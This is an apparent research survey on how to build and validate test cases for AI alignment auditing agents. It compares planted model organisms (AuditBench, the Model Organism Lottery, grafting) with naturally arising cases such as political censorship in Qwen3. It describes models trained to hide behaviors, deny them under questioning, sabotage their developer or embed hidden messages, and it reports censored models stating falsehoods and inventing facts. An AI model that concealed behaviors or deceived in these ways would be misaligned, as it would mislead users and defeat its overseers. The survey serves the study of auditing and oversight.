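# Unplanted behaviors of open-weight models as test and training cases for AI auditing agents

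## What is a natural case, and why would an auditing agent need one?

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviors. The auditor talks to the model, sometimes examines its internal computations, and then reports what it tends to do, such as flattering its users or cheating on programming tasks it cannot solve. Large AI companies now do this routinely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed evaluations and monitoring as a way to find out what a model is like.

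Bricken, Wang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic noted in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that human audits take time and are hard to validate, so they automated the work. An auditing agent is an AI agent that questions and inspects another model, called the target, and reports what behaviors the target has.

### Why auditing agents need an answer key

When an audit finds nothing, the target may be fine or the auditor may have missed a problem, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the target behaves. One of the agents that Bricken and colleagues built found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. The same agent also found behaviors in Claude 4, Anthropic's product at the time, such as a "spiritual bliss" state in which long conversations drift into mystical talk. But nobody has a full list of Claude 4's behaviors, so nobody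 can say what share of them the agent found.

Known answers also expose false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an auditing agent together audit three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and two benign models. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. If the test had included only saboteurs, an auditor that flagged every model would have scored just as well.

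The need is even greater when an agent is being trained to audit than when it is only being tested. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a judge scores an audit only on whether it sounds convincing, the agent gets better at sounding convincing. If the score comes from comparing the audit with an answer key that describes what the target really does, the agent has to find the behavior or some other way to get the answer.

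### Open-weight models and post-training

Much of this research uses open-weight models, which are language models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families. A researcher who has the parameters can read the model's internal activations, retrain it, or force it to begin a reply with chosen words. The researcher can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, which is hard to do when a company hosts the model and can update it at any time.

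Training such a model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example prompts and responses.
- Preference training teaches the model which of several possible responses is better. In one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and training makes the first more probable relative to the second.
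- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a reward (for a correct answer to a math problem, for example) determines which of them training reinforces.

Unwanted habits can arise at any of these stages. The example responses may share a quirk that nobody noticed, the people or models who choose between responses may favor long or agreeable ones, or a reward may have a loophole. A developer can also use the same stages to train in a behavior on purpose and say little about it publicly.

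### AuditBench, a suite of planted cases

The simplest way to get an answer key for an auditing agent is to train a chosen behavior into a model yourself. Models made this way are called planted cases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale than any earlier work, releasing 56 target models that cover 14 behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as flattery, show up in nearly every reply, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another favors Russia's geopolitical interests in conversations about policy. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

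All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct playing a fictional assistant, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". Each model's behavior comes from a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes what a model does while its original parameters stay fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the adapters in two ways. Transcript distillation uses 6,000 chats, half demonstrating the behavior and half ordinary conversation. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior. These documents contain no demonstrations, but training on them is enough to make the model act that way when its prompt says it is PRISM-4.

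Models made like this often admit to the behavior when asked, which would defeat the purpose of an audit. In a first account of the benchmark, from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. So the team trained a second adapter against confession. An automated questioner provokes confessions, another model rewrites them into replies that don't reveal the behavior, and the target is trained on the rewritten replies. Half of the models are trained with plain SFT. The other half are trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. KTO cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively, though the team measured these rates before fixing a data fault in the KTO models. Combining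 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confession gives 56 models.

The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It is told that PRISM-4 has a planted behavior and that its task is to find it. The agent can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to at most ten predictions. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares these with the answer key and marks the run a success if any of them identifies the planted behavior; vague predictions don't count. Each target gets 16 runs, so each tool's overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

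Allowing ten guesses is generous, because the agent loses nothing for nine wrong predictions, each of which could take a real audit team hours to check. The score measures whether the agent can get the right behavior onto a shortlist. It doesn't measure how far anyone should trust the rest of the shortlist, which Treutlein's benign models come closer to testing.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes a large batch of text openings, and the target continues them as plain text, without chat formatting. The way the researchers trained the target made at least as much difference as the tools did. Averaged over tools, the agent found the behavior in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT against confession, and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the transcript-trained models with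 KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", which is their most important finding for the choice of test cases. They ran each tool on its own, on fixed prompts, and checked whether the output contained good evidence of the planted behavior. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. Some went unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools hindered the agent. Petri, an open-source program that runs many probing conversations automatically, supplied summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones. When the agent read these summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as in runs with chat alone, and in half of these runs it spent its questions on ideas taken from Petri. Overall success fell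 to 30.9%.

Agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from clear evidence. One target becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

The gap only appears when an agent carries out a whole investigation, forms its own hypothesis and commits to it. A collection of replies labeled true or false would not have revealed it. The answer key therefore has to describe what the model does in general and when, and any replacement for planted cases needs the same kind of answer key.

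### What makes a case natural

The models in AuditBench also have unplanted behaviors. Llama 3.3 had its own quirks before anyone retrained it. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation because an agent may find a real problem other than the planted one, which makes it harder to define success on the benchmark. In an actual audit, finding such a problem would count as a success.

A natural case is a released model with a documented behavior that resulted from a developer's ordinary work on a model for release, rather than from a researcher planting it as a test. The developer may or may not have intended the behavior. When the case is used to test or train an auditing agent, that behavior is the right answer.

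A behavior is a natural case if the people who trained the model did not put it there as an exercise for auditors. Political censorship in Qwen3 is a natural case, even though the developer intended it. The false rebuttals of Tülu 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, are also a natural case, and nobody intended them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied the Qwen3 censorship in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* because they suspected that planted models are poor proxies for dishonesty that arises without researchers' help. They later built a test around the censorship, but it is still a natural case because the developer did not train the model for that purpose.

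A deliberate policy and an accident both count as natural cases for an auditing agent because each came out of the complete training of a real product, and nobody adjusted it to be easy or hard to find. Researchers can't check the answer key the same way for both, though. Someone at the developer knows what the censorship was supposed to cover and could in principle confirm it, but nobody designed the accident, so researchers have to work out its boundaries from the outside.

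"Natural" already has a different meaning in this field. Researchers use the term model organism for a model made or chosen to study one property, and Francis Rhys Ward's post *Three types of model organism* sorts these by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible, in the hope that a safety technique that works on them will also work on the real problem. Constructed organisms are direct attempts to build the AI that people worry about, such as one that schemes toward a goal, to learn how it behaves. Researchers make natural organisms by altering a training pipeline in a realistic way and observing what results.

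Ward counts AuditBench as worst-case, a label that fits loosely at best. A commenter called it bad security thinking to hope that a worst-case model is harder than reality, and the reply was that one should have good reason to believe that it is. There is little reason to believe this of AuditBench. Several of its behaviors are visible in ordinary conversation, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models in which a behavior emerged more diffusely.

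Researchers cause the behavior in all three of these types, so even a natural organism in Ward's sense is not a natural case in the sense used here. It belongs to an intermediate category. Ward's example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as code with security holes, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers chose the training data but not the broad misbehavior, which they had to discover by testing the model afterwards. Unlike people studying a released product, they can train the same model without the intervention and compare the two.

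| Case | Who caused the behavior? | Did they intend it? | Did they mean it as a test? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench models | Researchers | Yes | Yes | Planted |
| Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Researchers | They chose the data, not the result | As an experiment | Middle |
| Censorship in Qwen3 | Developer | Yes | No | Natural |
| False rebuttals in Tülu 3 | Developer | No | No | Natural |

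One reason an agent needs the last two rows, even though the first is much tidier, is that planting can leave traces that lead to the answer. For example, AuditBench includes a model trained to favor Anthropic researchers. Plain chat rarely exposed this behavior, but when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of them. The agent followed this up and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A released model has trained on a very wide mix of subjects, so the users it imagines are much less likely to point to a single habit. An agent that relies on such leaks could do very well on AuditBench and poorly on Qwen3.

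The agent's instructions also contain assumptions. Sheshadri and colleagues tell their agent that standard refusals are definitely not the behavior it is looking for. That is sensible for PRISM-4, but in a censored model a refusal may be the first clue, and an agent that had learned to ignore refusals might miss it.

How far natural cases can replace planted ones depends on realism, the certainty of the answer key, contamination, and supply. Realism is the main attraction of natural cases, and the size of that advantage depends on how much planted behaviors differ from the ones that turn up in products. Planted cases start with more certain answer keys because their makers know what they trained for, while the key to a natural case is somebody's finding and may be incomplete or wrong. Contamination, an agent's prior exposure to the answer, is a danger for any case that people have written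 about, and it is worst for the famous ones. For example, an agent may well know that Qwen3 censors discussion of the Tiananmen protests before asking it any questions. Planted cases are also easier to supply, because a team can train another one when it needs it, whereas a natural case has to turn up in a released model, and then someone has to document it well enough to write a key.

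## Are planted behaviors realistic enough to stand in for real ones?

A planted case is a good test only if an auditing agent that succeeds on it would also tend to succeed on a model whose behavior nobody planted. That depends on how realistic the planted case is, and "realistic" can mean several things here. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note by a team that studies the motivations of models, separates three properties:

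- Training realism concerns where the behavior came from. Could it emerge and persist in a training pipeline that a developer might plausibly use?
- Realism of behavior concerns the rest of the model. Apart from the planted behavior, does it act like something a company would release?
- Severity is how strongly and reliably the model shows the behavior in the situations where it should appear.

A natural case is automatically realistic in the first two ways, because it came out of a real pipeline and somebody released it. Researchers can make a planted case as severe as they like, which they can't do with a natural one, but they have to work to make it realistic. AuditBench's behaviors, for example, come from giving a finished assistant extra training focused on a single subject. This matters to an auditor if such training leaves traces that a tool can detect.

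### Traces of narrow training

When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared these numbers in models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. They gave both versions the same 10,000 passages of random web text and looked at the first five tokens of each passage. At each of the five positions they took the activations h in the middle layer, subtracted, and averaged over all the passages:

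δ = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original model)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the passages had nothing to do with it. Minder and colleagues showed this in two ways. They used Patchscope, an existing technique that inserts δ into a prompt to make the model name the tokens δ represents. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. They also steered the models by adding a scaled copy of δ to their activations as they wrote. When the researchers steered a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started on a "Cake Baking Method".

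The team then gave these results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad training objective for 91% of them. With the traces alone, it did so for 82%. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

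Ordinary post-training doesn't hide the traces of planted behaviors. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared the planted models with the raw pretrained model, so that δ also contained everything the model learned in becoming an assistant, and the agent's grades were about as good as before. But chat tuning by itself, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that reads δ should therefore reveal much less about a released model than about a planted one.

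Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document shares a theme, the model can predict the documents slightly better by representing that theme on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if they had overfit, but the result for the third was unclear.

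If the problem is that the data are too uniform, adding unrelated data should help, and it did. The researchers added varying amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one tenth as much web text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, which may be part of the reason its traces faded.

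### The same quirk, trained in different ways

Training methods are hard to compare because, when a tool finds a behavior in one model and misses it in another, the first model may simply show the behavior more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by planting the same quirk in many ways and matching how often the models showed it.

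The team used three harmless quirks. Some models hold eight false beliefs about cakes, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Others favor Italian dishes when a user asks about food, and others mention submarines whenever the subject is military. Most of the work used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and training steps are public, and the team repeated it on Google's Gemma 3 1B. In total, they trained 61 models with seven methods.

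Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished assistant, using synthetic documents, example transcripts or DPO, each with the quirk data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, which Szablewski and colleagues call integrated DPO, is more realistic. They went back to the checkpoint before OLMo's own DPO stage and reran that stage on about 378,000 preference pairs, after changing or adding fewer than 2.5% of them so that the preferred responses showed the quirk. The model learns the quirk along with everything else the stage teaches, much as it might absorb an unnoticed bias in real preference data.

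The team also made 96 "student" models by distillation, which means training a clean model on the answers that a model with the quirk, its "teacher", gives to a set of prompts. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits through hidden signals in the data.

Szablewski and colleagues matched the models by quirk expression rate, the share of responses that show the quirk on 435 prompts where it should appear. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the expression rates within each family were close. The OLMo models had rates of 23–31% for the cake beliefs, 9–15% for Italian food and about 75–81% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in at most 1% of responses. The main comparison leaves out the submarine models trained on documents because their ordinary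 output alone gave the quirk away.

The researchers tested four white-box tools, meaning tools that use a model's internals:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the activation difference to the model as it writes, as in the earlier study.
- The logit lens converts activations in any layer directly into the tokens that the model would favor if that layer were its last.
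- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer.

In the main tests each tool worked on the difference between the quirky model and an earlier checkpoint without the quirk.

The submarine family shows how much the training method matters. The table's last column gives the probability assigned to quirk-related words by the logit lens at the last layer.

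| Training method (OLMo, submarine quirk) | Training examples | Responses with the quirk | Logit-lens probability on quirk words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 385,283 | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 640 | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards, quirk data only | 368 | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 3,040 | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 1,040 | 75.2% | 68.7% |

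A user would see about the same preference for submarines in all five models, but the quirk shows up twenty times as strongly under the logit lens in the last as in the first. The ranking of the methods varies by quirk. For the cake beliefs, the two document-trained models had the highest logit-lens scores, at 2.1% and 2.4%, and no other method scored above about 0.2%. For Italian food, integrated DPO had the highest score, also 2.4%, but that score came from a middle layer where Szablewski and colleagues judged scores to be at or below noise level.

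Integrated DPO was more consistently hard for the other tools. Activation oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest scores on it in nearly every family, on both base models. Averaged over families, an investigator using the activation oracle's output identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on the integrated models.

Distillation had an even larger effect. The oracle's success rate averaged 41.1% for directly trained models and 16.3% for their students, at matched expression rates. The students' rate depended on how the teacher had learned the quirk: 28.9% for transcript-trained teachers, 21.7% for document-trained teachers and 5.6% for DPO-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that some planted models are easy to read because their training data have an unnatural style. A student never sees those data and learns the quirk only from the teacher's ordinary answers.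 This makes distillation a simple way to produce hard test cases. But students were comparatively easy to read when their teachers had only been instructed to show the quirk, perhaps because these students also showed it more often where it didn't belong.

Mixing in unrelated data helped much less than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant, so mixing could not hide the quirk by weakening it. They also later found that about 36% of one dataset they mixed in was duplicates, which may have made it a poor substitute for varied data.

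When the team regenerated the submarine data synthetically, the quirk became harder to read with the logit lens and with steering, even though the model expressed it just as often. Switching from OLMo to Gemma changed the ranking of methods in some families. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the team checked this only for the cake beliefs, which were hard to read anyway.

The tools generally did much worse without an earlier checkpoint for comparison. This matters for natural cases because many released models come without a checkpoint from just before the behavior appeared. An earlier version of the study by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, among the main tools. The later version moves them to an appendix because only one of 12 models scored above the noise on the main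 measure.

These are very small models with harmless quirks, and no agent carried out a full investigation. The experiments measure how much a tool's output shows, but an agent can ignore or misread good output, as Sheshadri and colleagues found on AuditBench. Still, a tool's score on a suite built with one or two training methods, such as AuditBench, could change a lot if someone rebuilt the suite with another method.

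### Is the rest of the model normal?

Activation traces only help an auditor who can read activations, but damage to the rest of the model could affect any audit, including one that uses only chat. Arcadia Alignment looked for such damage in AuditBench models, models with emergent misalignment, and a set of models trained to play characters such as a poet. It found that most of these models still did well on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but they became worse at following precise instructions and their preferences became less coherent.

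To measure coherence, the team asks a model to choose one item from each of many pairs and fits a utility score to the choices. If P is the fitted probability that the model prefers the first item of a pair, decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over the pairs. A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one with firm, consistent preferences scores 1. More capable models tend to score higher, and almost every model with a planted behavior scored well below the model it came from.

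Some failures were visible in the transcripts. Qwen3 14B normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. In an AuditBench version trained to defer to users, the share of replies with correct reasoning blocks fell from 100% to 56%. Some of the rest began with junk tokens, and others had no proper block.

The failure most relevant to auditing is leakage of the training data. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models without telling them that they were the fictional PRISM-4, and 15.2% still mentioned PRISM-4 or its maker, Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those completions also stated the hidden behavior as fact. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, the flattery model replied that the author was fascinated by PRISM-4's habit of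 offering personal praise. If the sample is typical, around 3% of all the completions stated the hidden behavior without being prompted to. An agent could succeed on such a model by collecting a few hundred random outputs and searching them for anything strange.

People who replied to the note disputed how much of this was serious. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had trained its models without reasoning and had made a new chat format for Qwen without the reasoning markers, which probably accounts for the broken blocks. The developer added that the Qwen models played little part in the project and that all the core results came from the Llama models. Another commenter objected to Arcadia Alignment's use of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The planted models had become worse at predicting web pages, but a chat model isn't meant to do that, so high perplexity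 doesn't show that anything is wrong. The same commenter said that the MMLU losses were small and that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow formatting instructions exactly. The commenter thought these models were still roughly as good at being assistants as before, but that their quirks were too obvious for a hard test of auditing.

The objections about perplexity and broken reasoning seem right. The loss of coherent preferences is harder to attribute to Qwen alone. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, retrained four of AuditBench's behaviors with the original settings on both Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. Training on synthetic documents cut decisiveness, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 84.8 to 41.6 in Llama and from 65.3 to 33.4 in Qwen. It also made the models less accurate about what exists. The unmodified Qwen model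 put the probability that Harry Potter is a real person at 1%, and the versions with planted behaviors put it at 55%, although none of the documents were about him.

Leakage obviously makes a model easier to audit, though it is less clear that lost coherence does. Leakage may also be common. In a reply to the note, a small team of independent researchers reported finding leaked training data in many public model organisms outside AuditBench, and described a way to exploit it. Their method has the target continue many text openings, then ranks the results by the gap in perplexity between the target and a trusted reference model. Text that is much more predictable for the target than for the reference is likely to come from the target's special training. The planted behavior often appeared in the top 10 or top 100 results. On AuditBench, an auditor that could read the top results had an average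 detection rate of 0.73, higher than with any other tool tested there, and its rate was close to perfect on the document-trained models. The researchers saw this as a weakness of the test cases, because a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, and a tool that depends on leakage would look far more useful than it is.

### Making planted cases more realistic

The most faithful way to plant a belief is to put the documents into pretraining, or into a stage just after it, and then run the whole of post-training. This is slow and expensive because every change to the documents means repeating post-training. Nutter and colleagues proposed a shortcut that they call grafting. They train an adapter on the pretrained model and then add the resulting change in parameters, Δ, to the finished assistant. Since

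assistant + Δ = pretrained model + Δ + (assistant − pretrained model),

the result approximates a model that first read the documents and then went through the existing post-training.

Grafting repaired much of the damage. Llama scored 73.3 for decisiveness, compared with 41.6 under the usual method, and Qwen's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real fell to 25%. But grafting also weakened some behaviors. On a 100-point scale of how clearly the models showed what they had learned, the grafted Llama models averaged 42.5, the ordinary planted ones averaged 74.6, and the unmodified model scored 27.2. Further training to conceal the behavior almost closed the gap between the grafted and ordinary planted models.

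Weaker behavior could explain some of the reduced damage, so another experiment in the study is more convincing. Nutter and colleagues planted false facts in Qwen and compared the grafted model with an earlier checkpoint of an ordinary planted model that had about the same strength of belief in the facts. The grafted model scored 60.1 on decisiveness, and the checkpoint scored 33.1.

Nutter and colleagues also tried the more expensive alternative to grafting once, for a concern for animal welfare. They trained the pretrained Qwen model on documents about this behavior, mixed with ordinary text, and then gave it a limited post-training of 200,000 examples. This model showed the behavior less strongly than a grafted one did (46 against 72) but had almost none of the confusion about what is real. Grafting avoided only about a third of that confusion in this experiment. So grafting can make a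 planted case more realistic, but still less realistic than a model that learned the behavior early in training. Nutter and colleagues didn't audit their models, so their work doesn't show whether grafted behaviors are harder to find.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) connected a model's condition to the success of an audit. They proposed checking each planted model for knowledge, chat quality, and how closely its written reasoning and activations resemble the original model's. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An auditing agent investigated the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. For each model, the agent started with ten of its biased answers, could then question it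 and use tools, and was scored from 1 to 5 on its description of the bias.

The checks predicted how visible the bias was, but the direction of the correlation differed between the race and gender biases. Among the race-bias models, those that had kept more medical knowledge showed more bias-related words in the Jacobian lens (a rank correlation of +0.49) and mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (+0.34). Among the gender-bias models, those with better chat quality showed fewer bias-related words in the lens (−0.40). The best predictor of success with chat alone was how often the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a correlation of +0.79).

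Wang and colleagues also reexamined 19 of the Lottery models. The logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original, with a correlation of +0.76 between its score and the model's MMLU score. Damage to a model can hide a behavior as well as expose it. Wang and colleagues give an example from Pando, an earlier suite of models that each follow a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The makers had trained these models to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor would have learned more from a less damaged model.

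They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, which made the medical models lose more of their knowledge. They also recommend blending the planted model with the original, so that each parameter is (1 − q) times the original's value plus q times the planted model's. In an example with the age bias, the model was just as biased at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but its knowledge and reasoning were closer to the original's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak.

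Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's, because the model had picked up the style of the added chats, such as frequent bullet lists. Minder and colleagues' recommendation to mix addresses a different problem, readable traces in the activations, and the medical models had almost none to begin with. Wang and colleagues did find such traces in the Lottery's document-trained cake models, where mixing in unrelated data might still be worthwhile despite its effect on style.

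### What a high score on planted cases can tell us

When a tool does well on planted cases, part of its success may come from how researchers planted the behavior. This risk is greatest for tools that compare a model with its earlier checkpoint and tools that sample large amounts of text to look for leaks. Readers can reasonably trust a score more if the tool also works on integrated and distilled versions of the same behavior.

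But none of these experiments included a natural case, so they can't show that natural cases are harder. Some natural cases are probably easier. AuditBench trained its models to deny their quirks, which most developers don't do, and a behavior that appears in ordinary conversation may take only a few questions to find. A collection of natural cases will also contain many conspicuous behaviors and few well-hidden ones, because people can only document what they notice.

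Natural cases aren't necessarily closer than planted ones to the threats that matter most. Much of the concern behind auditing is that a future model might pursue a goal of its own and hide it from its developers. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics has a realistic training history and is otherwise normal, but a planted model that has learned to deny what it is doing may be more like that future model. No current test case clearly has both a realistic training history and the kind of behavior that matters most.

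Testing whether natural cases are harder than planted ones requires running the same techniques on both. Casademunt and colleagues did this with Qwen3's censorship, where some techniques that had worked on planted secrets failed.

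## What does political censorship in Chinese models offer as a test?

Political censorship is the most developed natural test case. Several groups have documented it independently, and Casademunt and colleagues built a set of questions that provoke it, with a list of facts for scoring the answers.

### How well established the behavior is

Chinese rules from the summer of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while none of the other five refused more than 2.8%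 of the time. Some Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often. DeepSeek did so for about 22% of questions, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Training on Chinese text that the government has already censored probably doesn't fully explain why Chinese models refuse more often. If it did, asking in English should remove most of the difference between Chinese and other models. Refusals did fall in English, but the gap between Chinese and other models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu caution that a comparison like this can't prove that regulation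 caused the censorship.

For an auditing test, it matters whether the censorship is in the model itself. A company can also censor with a separate filter, which isn't included when someone downloads the model's parameters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports experiments in which ten models received the same request with only its political subject changed. Open-weight models also refused selectively, but the experiments couldn't distinguish trained-in restrictions from filters. There is little doubt that Qwen3's censorship is in the models themselves, because Casademunt and colleagues retrained them and altered their activations, which requires access to the parameters.

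The censorship has also become harder to see. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that refusals on sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations of Qwen models, while the answers rose to the top of a scale measuring how closely they followed the Chinese government's narrative. Counting refusals alone would suggest that the censorship was gone. This makes the newer models better practice for an auditing agent, which has to notice that a fluent and cooperative answer is false.

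Only some Chinese models are good test cases. Frank screened 46 models for political discrimination and, using 32 prompts per condition, found it concentrated in a few models of Chinese origin. A first pass with 8 prompts per condition had suggested it was widespread. Casademunt and colleagues found censorship in the Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, but GLM, MiMo and Kimi answered most of the study's questions honestly.

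### The earlier proposal

Casademunt and colleagues credit the original idea to two co-authors, Tran and Jakkli. An earlier forum post proposed censored models as natural examples of models that withhold information.

In a small demonstration in the post, one researcher who knew nothing about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, tried to learn about it only by questioning a Qwen3 model. The model called it a cult and made up examples of criminal sentences. When pressed, it promised not to lie, then blamed the movement for the harm its members had suffered. The researcher came away believing that Falun Gong was a small, violent group whose members had gone to prison for fraud. In reality, it had tens of millions of practitioners, and international investigations have documented mass detention and torture of its members.

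False answers are harder for an auditor to handle than refusals. An auditor can keep rephrasing a question until a model that only refuses answers it, but if the model also states falsehoods, the auditor has to work out which answer is true.

The proposal included a test for auditing agents that used a fact the agent could not have learned in training. In November 2024 a man drove an SUV into a crowd in the Chinese city of Zhuhai and killed 35 people, and he was executed in January 2025. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had learned about this in training, but the investigating agent, built on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not. Kimi's replies either denied the attack or admitted it but got details wrong. The researchers asked Kimi what had happened to the driver, gave up, and assumed it had not learned the answer. Then an agent wrote the opening words of Kimi's reply, and Kimi completed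 the sentence with the correct date of the execution.

Agents rarely did this well. They did poorly when they had to discover the attack themselves, and better when they knew from the task that there had been one. A tool for reading Kimi's internal predictions didn't help, though the researchers spent little time on it. They ran only five investigations per task with chat alone, and the attack was the only thing they could find that the target knew and hid but the agent didn't know. Casademunt and colleagues used many well-known facts instead of one obscure one. That gave them enough questions to compare techniques, but an agent will already know most of the answers.

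### How to tell concealment from ignorance

A model that gives a false answer about the Tiananmen protests may have learned the truth and then been trained not to state it, or it may never have learned the truth. Only the first kind of model tests whether an auditor can uncover hidden knowledge.

Casademunt and colleagues' main evidence that Qwen3 contains the censored facts is that it sometimes answers correctly. If you ask the same question several times, one answer may repeat the official position and another may give the names and events that the first left out. If correct details keep appearing, they must be stored somewhere in the model, because guessing wouldn't reliably produce facts such as that Liu Xiaobo helped write a manifesto called "Charter 08" and that the police detained him for it.

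This argument is strong for specific facts and weaker for claims that a model could get right by chance, such as whether a protest turned violent. It also has to be made separately for each fact. Qwen3-32B had clearly learned that the authorities harassed Liu Xiaobo's wife after the Nobel Prize, but several of its more open answers each gave her a different wrong name, while others correctly called her Liu Xia. Some of its errors therefore probably come from poor memory, which techniques for eliciting honesty won't fix.

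Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give a stricter definition. They say that a model tells a knowing falsehood when it states something that it believes to be false, and they accept three kinds of evidence about what it believes:

- The conversation itself contains clear evidence of the truth, such as the result of a search.
- The model has some pressure or incentive to say something false, and when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible, it gives the true answer with high probability.
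- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by learning the fact.

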